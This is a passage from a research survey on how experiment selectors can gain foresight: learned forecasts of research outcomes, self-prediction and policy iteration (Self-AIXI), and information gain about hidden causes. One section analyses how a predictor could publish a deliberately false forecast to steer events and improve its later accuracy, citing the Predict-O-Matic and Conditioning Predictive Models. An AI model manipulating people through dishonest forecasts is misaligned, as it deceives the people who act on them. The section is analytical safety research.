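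Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used a label of the first type. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and recorded which one did better on more benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for looking up earlier papers. The model picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 test pairs, each containing at least one idea that appeared after its knowledge cut-off. On 45 pairs from language research, it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the majority vote of five human experts. On 35 unpublished ideas, it was right 63.6% of the time.

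In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and asked language models which idea in a pair would score higher on a particular benchmark. A small model with 8 billion parameters was right 77.1% of the time after training, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. Mule and colleagues suggest using such a model to shortlist ideas before anyone runs an experiment. Wen and colleagues suggest using theirs to rank ideas or to provide the reward when training systems that propose them.

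Neither label gives an idea credit for what it made possible later. A method that scored poorly on its benchmarks would still count as the loser, even if it led to a much better method two years later. A selector that used a perfect version of either rating would rank ideas by their own results, much as a strict one-step score does. Building an instrument produces no benchmark result, so the training data would offer little guidance on how to rate it.

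In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) chose a label that does include later events. They define a paper's impact as the total number of citations it is expected to receive over all future years. This has the form of an undiscounted value-to-go, with citations as the reward. In practice, they used the citations that papers had already received. They trained a model called Scientific Judge on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period to predict which paper in each pair had more citations.

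These results are the most direct evidence here that forecasts of later events improve as models become more capable. After training on this task, models from the same family with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters were right on 61.9%, 76.6% and 81.5% of test pairs, respectively. On papers published in 2025, after the period covered by the training data, they were right on 66.3%, 68.8% and 73.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking reached 81.6% on the main test without this training. General language models may therefore already be able to make such forecasts, though GPT-5.4's training data may have included some of the papers and information about their later influence.

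Tong and colleagues then used the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which takes the title and abstract of a paper and proposes a follow-up idea. For each paper, the model generates a group of ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The reward is immediate and Scientific Thinker never searches over sequences of projects, but its training favors ideas that the judge predicts will attract citations for years. In the evaluation, its ideas won more often than those of the models it started from. But the evaluation also relied on judgments of potential impact, so it doesn't show that carrying out the ideas would lead to important discoveries.

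Citations are an imperfect measure of an experiment's value-to-go. They can reward building tools, because researchers who use an instrument or dataset often cite the paper that introduced it. But they also reward popular topics, and they don't measure progress towards answering a particular question. The judge learned from abstracts of finished papers, which often state the results, but a selector has to rate an experiment before it is run. For papers from 2025, the label covers less than two years of citations. Tong and colleagues don't report whether Scientific Thinker proposes tools or other prerequisites more often than an untrained model does. In the running example, such an increase would be the most relevant sign of foresight.

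Citations and other historical labels also depend on what researchers chose to do next. Those choices may have been poor, but a forecast can still be useful. Suppose that in past investigations, only one in twenty laboratories that made the first build went on to finish the instrument, while the rest returned to direct tests. Laboratories that started with direct tests never built anything. The average total cost after starting with the build was then 1 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 37 = 36.25, compared with 37 after starting with a direct test.

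A selector with an accurate forecast of these averages would choose the first build by a small margin. At the next choice, finishing the instrument would have a total of 2 and returning to direct tests a total of 37, so the selector would finish the instrument, which most of the laboratories had abandoned. It would choose the first build as long as more than about 3% of the laboratories that started the instrument had finished it. A forecast based on mediocre decisions can therefore lead to better ones, provided the records contain some examples of the better route.

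Hassoon and Dredze suggest a label closer to the quantity in the Bellman equation. For future work, they propose training a forecast on completed investigations, with each past state labelled by the actual cost of reaching the goal from there. How useful this training is would depend on which selector produced the records. For instance, one-step information gain never built a tool in their main simulation, so its records would contain no state in which a tool existed. A forecast trained only on those records would have no evidence of what the tools were worth.

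## Predicting its own later choices

A selector can also forecast the remaining cost by predicting what it will do next. In the running example, the first build is useful only if the selector later finishes the instrument, so the build's score depends on the later choices the self-model predicts. Better choices lead to better forecasts, which can further improve the choices. Enough rounds of this improvement can make a short-sighted selector choose as well as a long-range planner.

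### One more step of foresight in each round

A selector that uses the strict information score keeps running direct tests, at an average cost of 37, and uses the exact test only if the instrument is already complete. Suppose a self-model has learned this policy, and the selector now scores each option by the total cost of taking it and then following the old policy.

At the start, the first build costs 1 + 37 = 38, because the self-model predicts that the selector will then return to direct testing. Testing directly costs 37, so the selector tests. But after one build, a second would cost 1 + 1 = 2, compared with 37 for direct testing, so the selector would build.

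Once the self-model has learned this new habit, the forecast for building first falls to 1 + 2 = 3, so the selector builds from the start. One round later, the forecast for testing first also falls, because the self-model now predicts that the selector will start building after a single test.

| Round | Predicted later behavior | No builds yet: build or test | One build made: build or test |
|---|---|---|---|
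| 1 | Tests directly until the instrument is complete | 38 or 37 | 2 or 37 |
| 2 | Finishes the instrument if one build exists | 3 or 37 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | Starts building at once | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |

The scores in round 3 are those of the best plan. The costs and predicted results of the tests and builds stayed the same throughout. The selector switched to building solely because the prediction of its own later choices changed, so it meets both conditions for implicit far-sightedness.

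Computer scientists call this procedure policy iteration, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Each round calculates the cost of following the current policy from every state, then picks the action in each state that would cost least if the current policy applied afterwards. The new policy never costs more than the old one, because each changed choice lowers the predicted cost of continuing. With finitely many policies, the rounds eventually reach a policy that no single change improves, and that policy satisfies the Bellman equation. Rollout, which follows one fixed rule after each candidate, performs a single round.

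Each round adds one build to the chain that the selector will start. With 20 builds, the first round corrects the choice just before the last build, and the selector starts the whole chain only in round 20. Finer corrections can take more rounds. With a lead of seven and no builds, the round-2 selector would build at a cost of 3, because the self-model predicts that testing directly would take about six more tests on average. In round 3, the self-model predicts a single test followed by building if necessary, at a cost of about 2.2, so the selector runs the test.

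### How a short-sighted forecast can confirm itself

In round 1 the selector improves its choice in a state it never reaches. A self-model that learns only from the selector's actual choices would have no record of that improvement. It would keep predicting that the selector returns to direct testing after a build, so the first build would still score 38 and the selector would keep testing. All forecasts about the tests it ran could be accurate, but no evidence would contradict the wrong forecast about what it would do after a build.

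More data of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose the self-model considers two descriptions of the selector. In one, the selector tests directly until the instrument is complete. In the other, it also tests directly at first, but finishes the instrument if a build exists. Both descriptions predict every choice that the selector has made so far, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. If the second description has weight w, the first build has a predicted cost of

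$$1+2w+37(1-w)=38-35w$$

This is below 37 when w is greater than 1/35, or about 3%. A selector that starts with a weight of 5% makes the first build and then discovers that it finishes instruments. One that starts with 2% keeps testing, and testing never changes that weight. If a direct test is right 55% of the time, the figure for direct testing is 136 and the threshold falls to about 0.7%, so a smaller starting weight is enough for the selector to make the first build.

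A developer can also remove the trap by running the selector in simulated states it hasn't reached, or by adding random choices. If the selector chooses randomly between building and testing on one step in ten, it makes an unplanned first build about once every 20 steps. It then chooses the second build because of that build's score, which gives the self-model the missing record.

### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, developed a general theory of an agent that works this way. They started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and its fit to past observations, and plans by exhaustive search. No computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it as a standard for what an agent could achieve in an unknown environment.

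Self-AIXI learns about its environment in the same way but uses a self-model instead of the search. It keeps a weighted mixture of possible environments, ξ, and a weighted mixture of policies that it might itself be following, ζ. After every action, it multiplies the weight of each policy by the probability which that policy gave to the action, and rescales. After a history h, its next action is

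$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

Here Q is the predicted total of discounted rewards if the agent takes action a now, its later actions follow ζ, and the environment follows ξ. The agent maximizes Q only over the current action, so by its own estimate its choice is at least as good as the behavior the self-model predicted. The action then enters the history, and the self-model learns from it. Catt and colleagues describe this as an agent predicting its own small improvements.

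Their main theorem states that, in any environment μ in the class the agent considers,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_{\mu}\big[V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h_{<t})\big]\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

V* is the value of the best plan according to the agent's beliefs, which is the plan AIXI would follow. The other V is the value of Self-AIXI's own policy. The average is over the histories that Self-AIXI produces. Self-AIXI's expected shortfall relative to AIXI therefore goes to zero in the long run, although the theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

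The proof first shows that the self-model learns to predict the agent's choices along the histories it actually produces. Picking the best current action then adds almost nothing to the value that the self-model already predicted. It remains to show that a policy which no single change would improve is close to the best plan, and for this Catt and colleagues need an extra condition, which they call "sensible off-policy". Let Δ(h) be the shortfall from the best plan after history h, and e the next observation and reward. The condition is that, from some time onwards,

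$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\sum_e \xi(e\mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)\Big]\le(1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big],\qquad 1+\alpha<\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

The left side is the average shortfall after whichever action leaves the agent furthest from the best plan. The right side uses the shortfall after the actions the agent takes. Under this condition, the agent's policy can't be much worse in the states it avoids than in those it visits.

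The variant of the running example in which direct tests never give 95% confidence shows why the proof needs this condition. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the selector tests forever, and would do so even after a first build. Its total discounted cost is 10 both from the start and after one build. The best plan costs 2.71 from the start and 1.9 after one build, so the selector's shortfall is 7.29 after a test and 8.1 after a build. The ratio is 1.11, which is exactly 1/γ and so just outside the condition. At the start, testing and building look equally good, because each costs 1 and leads to a further discounted cost of 9. The selector therefore passes the one-step check even though its total cost is almost four times the minimum.

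Catt and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that Self-AIXI satisfies the condition except in some exotic classes of environment. Their theorem therefore shows that self-prediction can replace planning if the agent isn't caught in this kind of trap, but leaves open whether the agent always avoids one.

Their experiments are less relevant to one-step selection than their theory is. They compared two practical approximations, both using tree search with 500 simulated futures per choice. To continue a simulation beyond the search tree, one chose actions at random and the other used a learned model of its own actions. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000 of 10,000 steps.

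| Environment | Random continuation | Self-model |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock, paper, scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

The self-model made a clear difference in the last three environments. But each result comes from a single run and still relied partly on search. The experiments therefore suggest that self-prediction can make search more efficient, though they don't test whether it can replace search.

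### Exploration and self-reference

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) notes that Self-AIXI must still explore enough to gather the right data. In *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), Kim and Lee call the original assumptions unjustified and build exploration into the agent by having Self-AIXI choose at random with a small probability τ. They prove that this agent eventually comes within a chosen margin of the best plan, without the off-policy condition. Every action has some chance of being chosen at every step, so the agent can't permanently avoid the states in which its self-model is wrong.

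A small shortfall remains because the agent never stops making random choices. For a related agent called AIQI, Kim and Lee show that a random-action rate of ε(1 − γ)/10 is low enough to keep the shortfall within ε, on a scale where the best possible value is 1. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this means one random action in a thousand. At that rate, the agent may need a very long time to correct its forecasts. With two actions available, the error bound in the proof becomes 2,000 times looser for each further step away from the agent's usual path.

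AIQI has no model of its environment and predicts its own total future reward directly. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail if it learns from a history that a different policy produced, because it then picks the action that would be best if that other policy made all the later choices. In the running example, a selector that learned only from another laboratory's records would get one round of improvement. To improve further, it would have to learn from its own improved choices.

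The theorems for both agents also require the predictor to consider a correct description of the agent's own behavior. This is difficult because the behavior depends on the predictor. A program that obtained a prediction of its next action and then did the opposite would make any definite prediction wrong. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) solves the problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. The oracle may answer at random in borderline cases, so it can consistently give the contrary program a 50% chance of each action.

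With such an oracle, Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI. Ordinary computation can approximate some of these oracles more and more accurately, but it does not show how accurate the approximation is at any given time. Wyeth and colleagues set aside the off-policy condition, and say that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

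Wyeth and colleagues also point out an ambiguity in the definition of Self-AIXI. One of the original equations does not update the self-model on the action under consideration, which they think is probably a mistake. The update can make a large difference. Suppose that, before its first choice, the selector's self-model gives 5% probability to a policy that builds the whole instrument at once and 95% to one that never makes a first build. Without the update, the first build has a predicted cost of 36.25, as it did when one laboratory in twenty finished the instrument. With the update, the selector treats its own action as evidence about what it will do later. Making the first build would rule out the second policy, so the predicted cost is 3.

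*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea. Its agents consider whole "universes", each describing the environment together with the agent and how it learns. An agent's own actions can therefore be evidence about its surroundings, including other agents that resemble it. For example, when two identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma, each can cooperate because its own choice indicates what the other will choose.

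An experiment selector could improve faster by predicting its own learning. Before any build, a self-model could predict that the selector would compare 2 with 37 after the first build and choose 37. The forecast for the first build would then be 3 without a separate round of experience. Catt and colleagues similarly note that a broad enough self-model in Self-AIXI can represent the whole cycle of evaluation and improvement.

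An agent that predicts its own learning may still miss the best plan. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come to follow policies that are close to the best response to their own beliefs, including their beliefs about themselves. A selector that never builds the instrument because it predicts that it would abandon it seems to fit this description. These results are theoretical and assume ideal Bayesian learning, so they don't show how often a trained system would predict its own improvement or remain stuck in this way.

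### An early selector that forecast its own measurements

Experiment selection used a practical form of self-prediction well before Self-AIXI. *GLASSES* (González, Osborne and Lawrence, 2015) is about finding the lowest value of an unknown function with few measurements. With two measurements on a line from 0 to 1, the usual one-step rule would probably place the first at the midpoint and the second at 1/4 or 3/4, which leaves half of the line unexplored. Full lookahead would have to find the best later location for every possible result, and the earlier lookahead methods that *GLASSES* cites went at most six steps ahead.

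GLASSES instead predicts where the selector would measure next. For each candidate location x, a simple routine produces a list of later locations. It repeatedly takes the most promising point according to the short-sighted rule, and lowers the appeal of the area around each point already on the list. The score is then

$$\Lambda_n(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\min(y_1,\dots,y_n,\eta)\big]$$

where η is the lowest value found so far, y₁ is the result at x and the other y's are the results at the predicted locations. The selector measures at the x with the lowest score, updates its model and repeats the process with one fewer measurement left.

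Suppose two candidates have the same predicted result, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the lowest value so far is 0. The short-sighted rule scores both at −0.40. GLASSES also accounts for where the selector would measure next. If the routine predicts that the second measurement after one candidate will repeat the first, that candidate's score stays at −0.40. If it predicts that the second measurement after the other will be independent of the first, with the same distribution, that candidate's score falls to −0.68, and GLASSES chooses it.

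González and colleagues report that looking dozens of measurements ahead in this way improved results on a set of test functions. The method is a borderline case of one-step selection because it simulates a sequence for each candidate but never searches for the best continuation. Its self-model is also crude, since the locations it predicts don't depend on the results of earlier measurements. The routine that predicts them doesn't learn from the improved choices GLASSES makes, so GLASSES performs something close to a single round of policy iteration.

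### Forecasts that make later events easier to predict

A predictive system can also affect the future through the forecasts it publishes. Suppose a laboratory decides how much to spend on an instrument after reading a forecast of whether it will work. If the forecast is 95%, the laboratory funds the project fully and the instrument works 95% of the time. If the forecast is 50%, it spends less and the instrument works half the time. Both forecasts are self-fulfilling, but the first leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the result and the second leaves 1 bit, so a system that chose between them for accuracy would publish the first.

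This becomes a form of foresight if the system gives up accuracy now to gain more later. Suppose today's event has a 50% chance whatever the forecast, but a false forecast of 90% would lead the laboratory to adopt a routine that makes ten later results 95% predictable. Otherwise, each of those results would have even odds. The usual logarithmic penalty is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome.

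| Forecast for today's event | Average penalty today | Average penalty for ten later results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, honest | 1.00 | 10.00 | 11.00 |
| 90%, false | 1.74 | 2.86 | 4.60 |

A system that minimized the total penalty across forecasts would publish the false forecast, while one that minimized each forecast's penalty separately would publish the honest one.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, explored such possibilities in a 2019 story about a machine called the Predict-O-Matic. Its characters disagree about whether a system that learns only to predict would begin to manipulate events. One compares the machine to a prediction market, in which traders can profit by causing surprises that only they foresaw. Competition for accuracy inside the machine might therefore make the world harder to predict for everyone else. Demski presented these ideas as conjectures and did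 not endorse any character's view.

A system can benefit from deliberately steering events through its forecasts only if those forecasts reach people or machines that act on them, and the resulting events count in its score. Training must also credit an earlier forecast for the later accuracy it makes possible, and the system must then find forecasts that exploit this, either by trial and error or by modeling the effects of what it publishes. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) questioned whether such a system would recognize itself. Its world model might include an accurate forecasting machine without identifying that machine as the source of its own outputs.

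A forecast can still affect events without any such recognition. Suppose a system predicts a 70% chance that a shared instrument will be overbooked. Researchers stay away, and the real chance falls to 30%. If the developers retrain the system on that result, it predicts 30%, researchers return, and the chance rises to 70% again. When people's reactions instead push events towards the prediction, retraining can settle on a self-fulfilling forecast. In both cases the forecasts affect events, but the system doesn't choose its forecasts to improve its later accuracy.

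Training on fixed past data doesn't reward steering, because the outcomes were recorded before the system makes its forecast. In the example above, announcing 90% would still raise the penalty for today's event from 1 to 1.74, but it could no longer make the ten later results more predictable. The same holds for standard language-model training. The model predicts each word from the recorded words before it, so an early mistake doesn't change the later text it has to predict.

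Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, assume a predictor that makes each output as accurate as possible and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier to get right. They warn that training on a prediction task alone doesn't determine how a system behaves in unfamiliar situations. They also note that a purely predictive model may still produce a planner's actions if it is predicting a planner. A self-model can do the same if it learns from a selector that already plans well, because its accurate predictions include that selector's long-range choices.

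An experiment selector that learns as it works doesn't have a fixed record either, because its forecasts determine which experiments it runs and so which results it can learn from. A wrong forecast can therefore confirm itself, as it did for the first build, even if training rewards only the accuracy of each separate prediction.

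## Information gain about a hidden cause that shows where to look next

A selector can also choose the experiment a planner would run first while forecasting only the next result. It still scores experiments by expected information gain, but it measures information about the hidden cause behind all the results instead of the answer it has to give. This one-step rule can match a deep search with a tiny fraction of the computation if the hidden cause is well chosen, but a bad choice can make it fail completely.

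### One question, two targets

Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely diseases, and a doctor can run test A or test B. In half of all patients, test A always identifies the disease and test B gives a random result. In the other half, test B always identifies the disease and test A gives a random result. The doctor can also ask a context question, which shows which group the patient belongs to but gives no information about the disease.

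If the target is the disease, the context question scores zero. Test A's result matches the disease 75% of the time, because it is always right in one group and right half the time in the other, so it scores 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. Test B scores the same. The selector therefore starts with a test, and its diagnosis after two questions is right 75% of the time, whichever question comes second.

Now let the target be the hidden cause, meaning the disease and the patient's group together. The context question scores 1 bit because it reveals the patient's group. Test A scores 0.5 bits because the disease determines its result in one group, but its result is random, with even odds, in the other. The selector therefore asks the context question first, then runs the test that works for that group and identifies the disease with certainty.

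A search to depth two would make the same first choice, but this selector only compares 1 with 0.5. If Z is the hidden cause, Y the answer and O the next result, and Z determines Y, then

$$I(Z;O)=I(Y;O)+I(Z;O\mid Y)$$

The first term is the information the result gives about the answer, and the second is the further information it gives about the hidden cause. For the context question the two terms are 0 and 1, and for test A they are 0.189 and 0.311. The second term gives the context question a positive one-step score, but it counts all details of the hidden cause equally, whether or not they will help later.

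### Why some useful question always scores above zero

Sengupta's single-author preprint, from a team at JPMorgan Chase, is the most detailed study of this change of target. Sengupta fixed the methods and predictions before each set of results and checked the theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but describes the checks as internal validation, not third-party replication.

The central theorem applies to problems with finitely many possible hidden causes, where the cause determines the answer and the results of different questions are independent once the cause is fixed. In such a problem, if any plan for asking questions beats answering immediately, at least one question gives information about the hidden cause on its own and so has a positive one-step score.

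The proof starts from the fact that a question scores zero only if each of its results is equally probable under every cause that is still possible. If every question scores zero, independence means that any combination of results is also equally probable under each of those causes, so the whole sequence leaves the belief unchanged.

That guarantee does not hold when the target is the answer. For example, suppose the answer is the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits, so it is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Observing either bit alone leaves the answer at even odds, so each observation scores zero, even though observing both determines the answer. If the target is instead the hidden cause, which here is the pair of bits, each observation scores 1 bit.

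The theorem promises only that some question will score above zero. It doesn't promise that the highest-scoring question is a good one.

### Comparisons with three-step search

Sengupta's main test was CUBE-NM, a public benchmark task that exposes short-sighted selection. Each case belongs to one of eight classes and one of five contexts. Its 50 features form five blocks of ten. The context determines which block contains the three binary digits that identify the class, and their positions within the block depend on the class. The selector chooses among 51 questions, one for the context and one for each feature. A separately trained classifier then predicts the class from the results.

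Of the two versions of three-step search, one planned for the best guess of its own world model, and the other used the grading classifier during the search. All the planners used the same fitted model, whose hidden cause was the pair of class and context. The table shows the average accuracy over five fits.

| Selector | 3 questions | 5 questions | 7 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, target is the class | 31.5% | 37.0% | 56.0% |
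| One-step, target is the hidden cause | 60.0% | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| Three-step search, own model's guess | 53.0% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Three-step search, grading classifier | 72.0% | 100% | 100% |

When the target was the hidden cause, the one-step selector chose the context question first in every fit. Listing that question last instead of first didn't change the result, so the program's tie-breaking order didn't cause it. Sengupta measures work as the number of question-and-result pairs a method evaluates. At seven questions, the selector evaluated about 1/6,600 as many pairs as the search that used the grading classifier.

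The one-step selector's 15.5-point lead over the lower-scoring search doesn't mean that it planned further ahead than a three-step search. In a case that Sengupta replayed, that search also requested the context first, but later used two questions on a block that the context had ruled out. After seven questions, its own model could already identify the class in every case, while the classifier used for grading often couldn't. The search with the perfect score also depended on the grading classifier, because it was tailored to that one. When four other classifiers graded the same choices, its accuracy fell to 88.5%, compared with 95.9% for the one-step selector.

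A noisy version of the task is less favorable to pure one-step selection. It has 16 settings, and the payoffs are again +1, −1 and 0, minus the cost of the questions. The best policy under the true probabilities earns 0.122 on average.

| Method | Average payoff | Share of the best | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-cause score, spends the whole budget | −0.054 | – | 1,533 |
| Hidden-cause score with a stopping rule | 0.043 | 35% | 1,573 |
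| Hidden-cause score with stopping and rollout | 0.062 | 51% | 61,110 |
| Two-step search | 0.028 | 23% | 14,856 |
| Three-step search | 0.065 | 54% | 738,271 |

Choosing questions by the score alone loses money because the questioning continues when further questions aren't worth their cost. The stopping rule checks whether continuing with the questions the score would choose is worth the cost. Rollout goes further by evaluating each possible next step on the assumption that the score chooses every later question. With both additions, the payoff is statistically indistinguishable from that of three-step search, with about a twelfth of the work.

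However, both additions simulate later steps. The stopping rule does so only to decide when to stop, and the one-step score still chooses each question, but a cap that banned all such simulation would exclude both. The 51% figure therefore shows how well the hidden-cause score guides a search that uses little compute, while 35% is closer to what one-step selection of questions can achieve by itself.

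### What changes when the model learns the hidden cause

In these comparisons, Sengupta supplied the class-and-context structure. In a further experiment, a general-purpose model had to learn it from 600 training cases. The model could divide each class into several hidden types, and Sengupta chose the number of types in two ways. One was cross-validation, which picks the number that best predicts cases left out of training, and the other was a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters.

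The penalized criterion always picked one type per class, so the hidden cause was just the class and the two one-step scores were identical. Cross-validation picked six types per class, which closely matched the true contexts. The table gives accuracy at seven questions.

| Selector | One type per class | Six types per class |
|---|---|---|
| One-step, target is the class | 43% | 56% |
| One-step, target is the hidden cause | 43% | 89% |
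| Three-step search, own model's guess | 45% | 80% |

This is the most direct evidence that a better world model can change a one-step selector's choices as planning ahead would. The scoring formula stayed the same, but with the richer model, which represented the context, the selector queried the context first in every episode. The richer model also predicted unseen cases better.

The evidence is narrow because it comes from five fits on one artificial task whose structure suits this kind of model. The richer model also helped three-step search, so part of the gain came from better probabilities rather than the change of target. But the selector targeting the class used the same improved probabilities and gained only 13 points, compared with 46 for the one targeting the hidden cause.

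Looking further ahead may help less on real problems. On nine real datasets, with at most three questions per case, three-step search earned only 0.010 more than two-step search on average, and the margin of error included zero.

### When the hidden cause records too much

The approach failed on a task called context parity. A fair context bit selects one of two blocks, each with two or three fair bits. The answer is the parity of the selected block, which is 1 if the block contains an odd number of ones. In some settings, noise reverses the answer 10% of the time. The best plan is to ask for the context and then for every bit in the selected block. With two-bit blocks, no noise and a penalty of 0.03 per question, this plan scores 1 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.91.

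Sengupta's fitted model used the complete list of bits as the hidden cause. Each question therefore reveals exactly one bit of it, so the context question ties with all the others, and small errors in the fitted probabilities determine which question comes first. Averaged over eight settings, full-depth search earned 0.78, while the hidden-cause score earned 0.07 with the stopping rule and 0.38 when rollout was added. Part of the shortfall came from the fit, since the version with only the stopping rule also earned 0.38 when it used the true probabilities.

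The problem disappears if the hidden cause is reduced to the context, the bits of the selected block and the answer. The context question still scores 1 bit, but a question about a bit from either block now scores 0.5, because half the time that bit belongs to the block that doesn't matter. The selector therefore picks the context question first and then the questions about the right block. With this description and the true probabilities, the stopping version matched full-depth search in all eight settings, with a nineteenth to a fifth of the work. Sengupta supplied the description by hand, so the result doesn't show that a model would learn it.

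A smaller example shows why the description matters. The answer is again the exclusive-or of two fair bits. A third question reveals a nuisance variable that is unrelated to the answer and has four equally likely values. The selector can choose at most two questions, each with a penalty of c ≤ 1/2. The table gives each question's initial score in bits.

| Question | Hidden cause is the two bits | Hidden cause also records the nuisance |
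|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 1 |
| Second bit | 1 | 1 |
| Nuisance | 0 | 2 |

Under the first description, the selector queries both bits, which determine the answer, for a payoff of 1 − 2c. Under the second, the nuisance scores highest. After querying it, the selector has one query left, which can reveal only one of the two bits, so the answer stays at even odds. Because this sequence can't yield a positive payoff, the stopping rule ends the process at once, for a payoff of 0.

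Rollout doesn't help. After trying the first bit, it follows the score, which selects the nuisance next instead of the second bit. Every first question therefore looks like a loss. With c = 0.1, recording the nuisance lowers the payoff from 0.8 to 0.

Exact two-step search earns 1 − 2c under both descriptions because it uses only the probabilities of the results and the answer, which are the same in both. Sengupta proves more generally that moving a question's random noise into the hidden cause leaves the value of every exact search unchanged. The hidden-cause score can change, because it measures information gained about the hidden cause, which the two descriptions define differently.

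The failure depends on the nuisance's number of values, the budget and the cost per question. A nuisance with only two values would tie with the bits instead of beating them. With a budget of three questions and a low enough cost, the stopping version asks about the nuisance and then both bits, so it wastes one question and earns 1 − 3c.

On the noisy version of CUBE-NM, adding a nuisance question with eight possible answers reduced the rollout version's payoff by 58% once the hidden cause recorded it. Even without a new question, the payoff fell to exactly zero in all 160 fits when the hidden cause recorded the random noise in the three most uncertain existing questions.

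Sengupta expected learned models to have the same problem and tested this with three nuisance questions that shared a separate hidden state. When cross-validation could choose up to six types per class, no selector picked a nuisance question first in any of 160 fits. When the limit was raised to ten, the hidden-cause score ranked one first in a single fit. This suggests that most of the risk comes from hidden causes that are hand-built or oversized. But a model that learned to predict everything, including irrelevant details, could be a better world model and still make this score worse at selecting questions.

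Another remedy is to ignore differences that don't affect the answer. An older score called ECED does this by favoring questions that separate pairs of hidden causes with different answers. On context parity, with the same oversized description, ECED earned 0.25 when it used the whole budget, compared with 0.04 for information about the hidden cause. With rollout, the figures were 0.49 and 0.38, both still well below full-depth search.

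### Language models that learn to ask for context

A language model can learn to ask context questions from a reward for later information, with the answer as the target throughout. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, a team at the University of Cambridge trained models to choose tests or questions using the reward

$$R_t=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\gamma^k\,r_{t+k}$$

where r is the expected information gain of one question about the answer, γ discounts later questions, and the model itself chooses the questions that follow. K = 1 gives the ordinary one-step score. K = 2 also credits a question with the information from the next one.

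In the two-disease example with γ = 0.9, the context question is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and Test A is worth 0.189 + 0.9 × 0.311 ≈ 0.47. Training with K = 2 therefore favors the context question, which gets no credit when K = 1.

The team tested this on a version of CUBE-NM with 32 diseases, three contexts, eight tests per context and one context test. A small language model with 0.6 billion parameters chose tests by their labels, without knowing in advance which was the context test. The table shows how often the most probable disease, given the results so far, was the right one.

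| Training reward | After 1 test | After 3 tests | After 5 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 5.2% | 21.9% | 30.2% |
| Two steps | 3.1% | 27.1% | 75.0% |

The model trained on two steps almost always queried the context first, which left it at chance level (1 in 32) after one test but far ahead after five. Each figure comes from a single training run. The trained model picks one test at a time without searching, but it is far-sighted because its training reward deliberately includes later information. It therefore resembles the selectors that learn a value-to-go more than Sengupta's, whose score never counts later results.

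The benefit was much smaller in Twenty Questions, where the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. Training on two steps added about 0.017 bits per question over three questions, while models trained on one step averaged about 0.48 bits per question over whole games. In open conversation, a question that is good immediately is often good in the long term too.

Zheng's method does change the target, through prompts instead of training. Zheng, in *Learning to Explore Through Information-Directed Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, a 2026 course report from Stanford, had a language model keep two written beliefs, one about the solution and one about which ways of investigating work. At each step, the model picks the action a that minimizes

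$$\frac{\Delta(a)^2}{I_a(A^*;y)}$$

The numerator is the squared shortfall in immediate information about the solution. The denominator is the information that the action's result y gives about A*, the best action. An action can therefore be selected because its result helps the model determine how to investigate, even if it reveals less about the solution.

In a worked example, the solution has a group and a side. One action gives 1.108 bits about the solution, of which 0.108 are about the group. A second action gives 1 bit, all about the group. Ordinary information gain picks the first action. The group also determines the best action, so the new rule divides by the bits about the group. The ratios are 0.099²/0.108 ≈ 0.091 for the first action and 0.207²/1 ≈ 0.043 for the second, and the new rule picks the second because its ratio is lower.

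These figures don't match the report's written definition of the shortfall, which measures it from the most informative available action. That action would have a shortfall of zero and would normally be chosen. The worked example instead measures both shortfalls from 1.207 bits, which may be the average gain for an agent that already knew the best action.

Zheng compared the method with prompts that maximized one-step information about the solution. On tasks that involved speeding up graphics-processor code, the new method raised the average speedup from 1.30 to 1.52 times. On programming in obscure languages, it raised the share of tests passed from 0.24 to 0.32. On predicting which cases the US Supreme Court would hear, the accuracy measure rose from 0.70 to 0.77, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gains can't be credited to the formula alone, because the language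 model itself estimated the formula's quantities and only the new method kept a written belief about strategies.

### Informing, building and foresight

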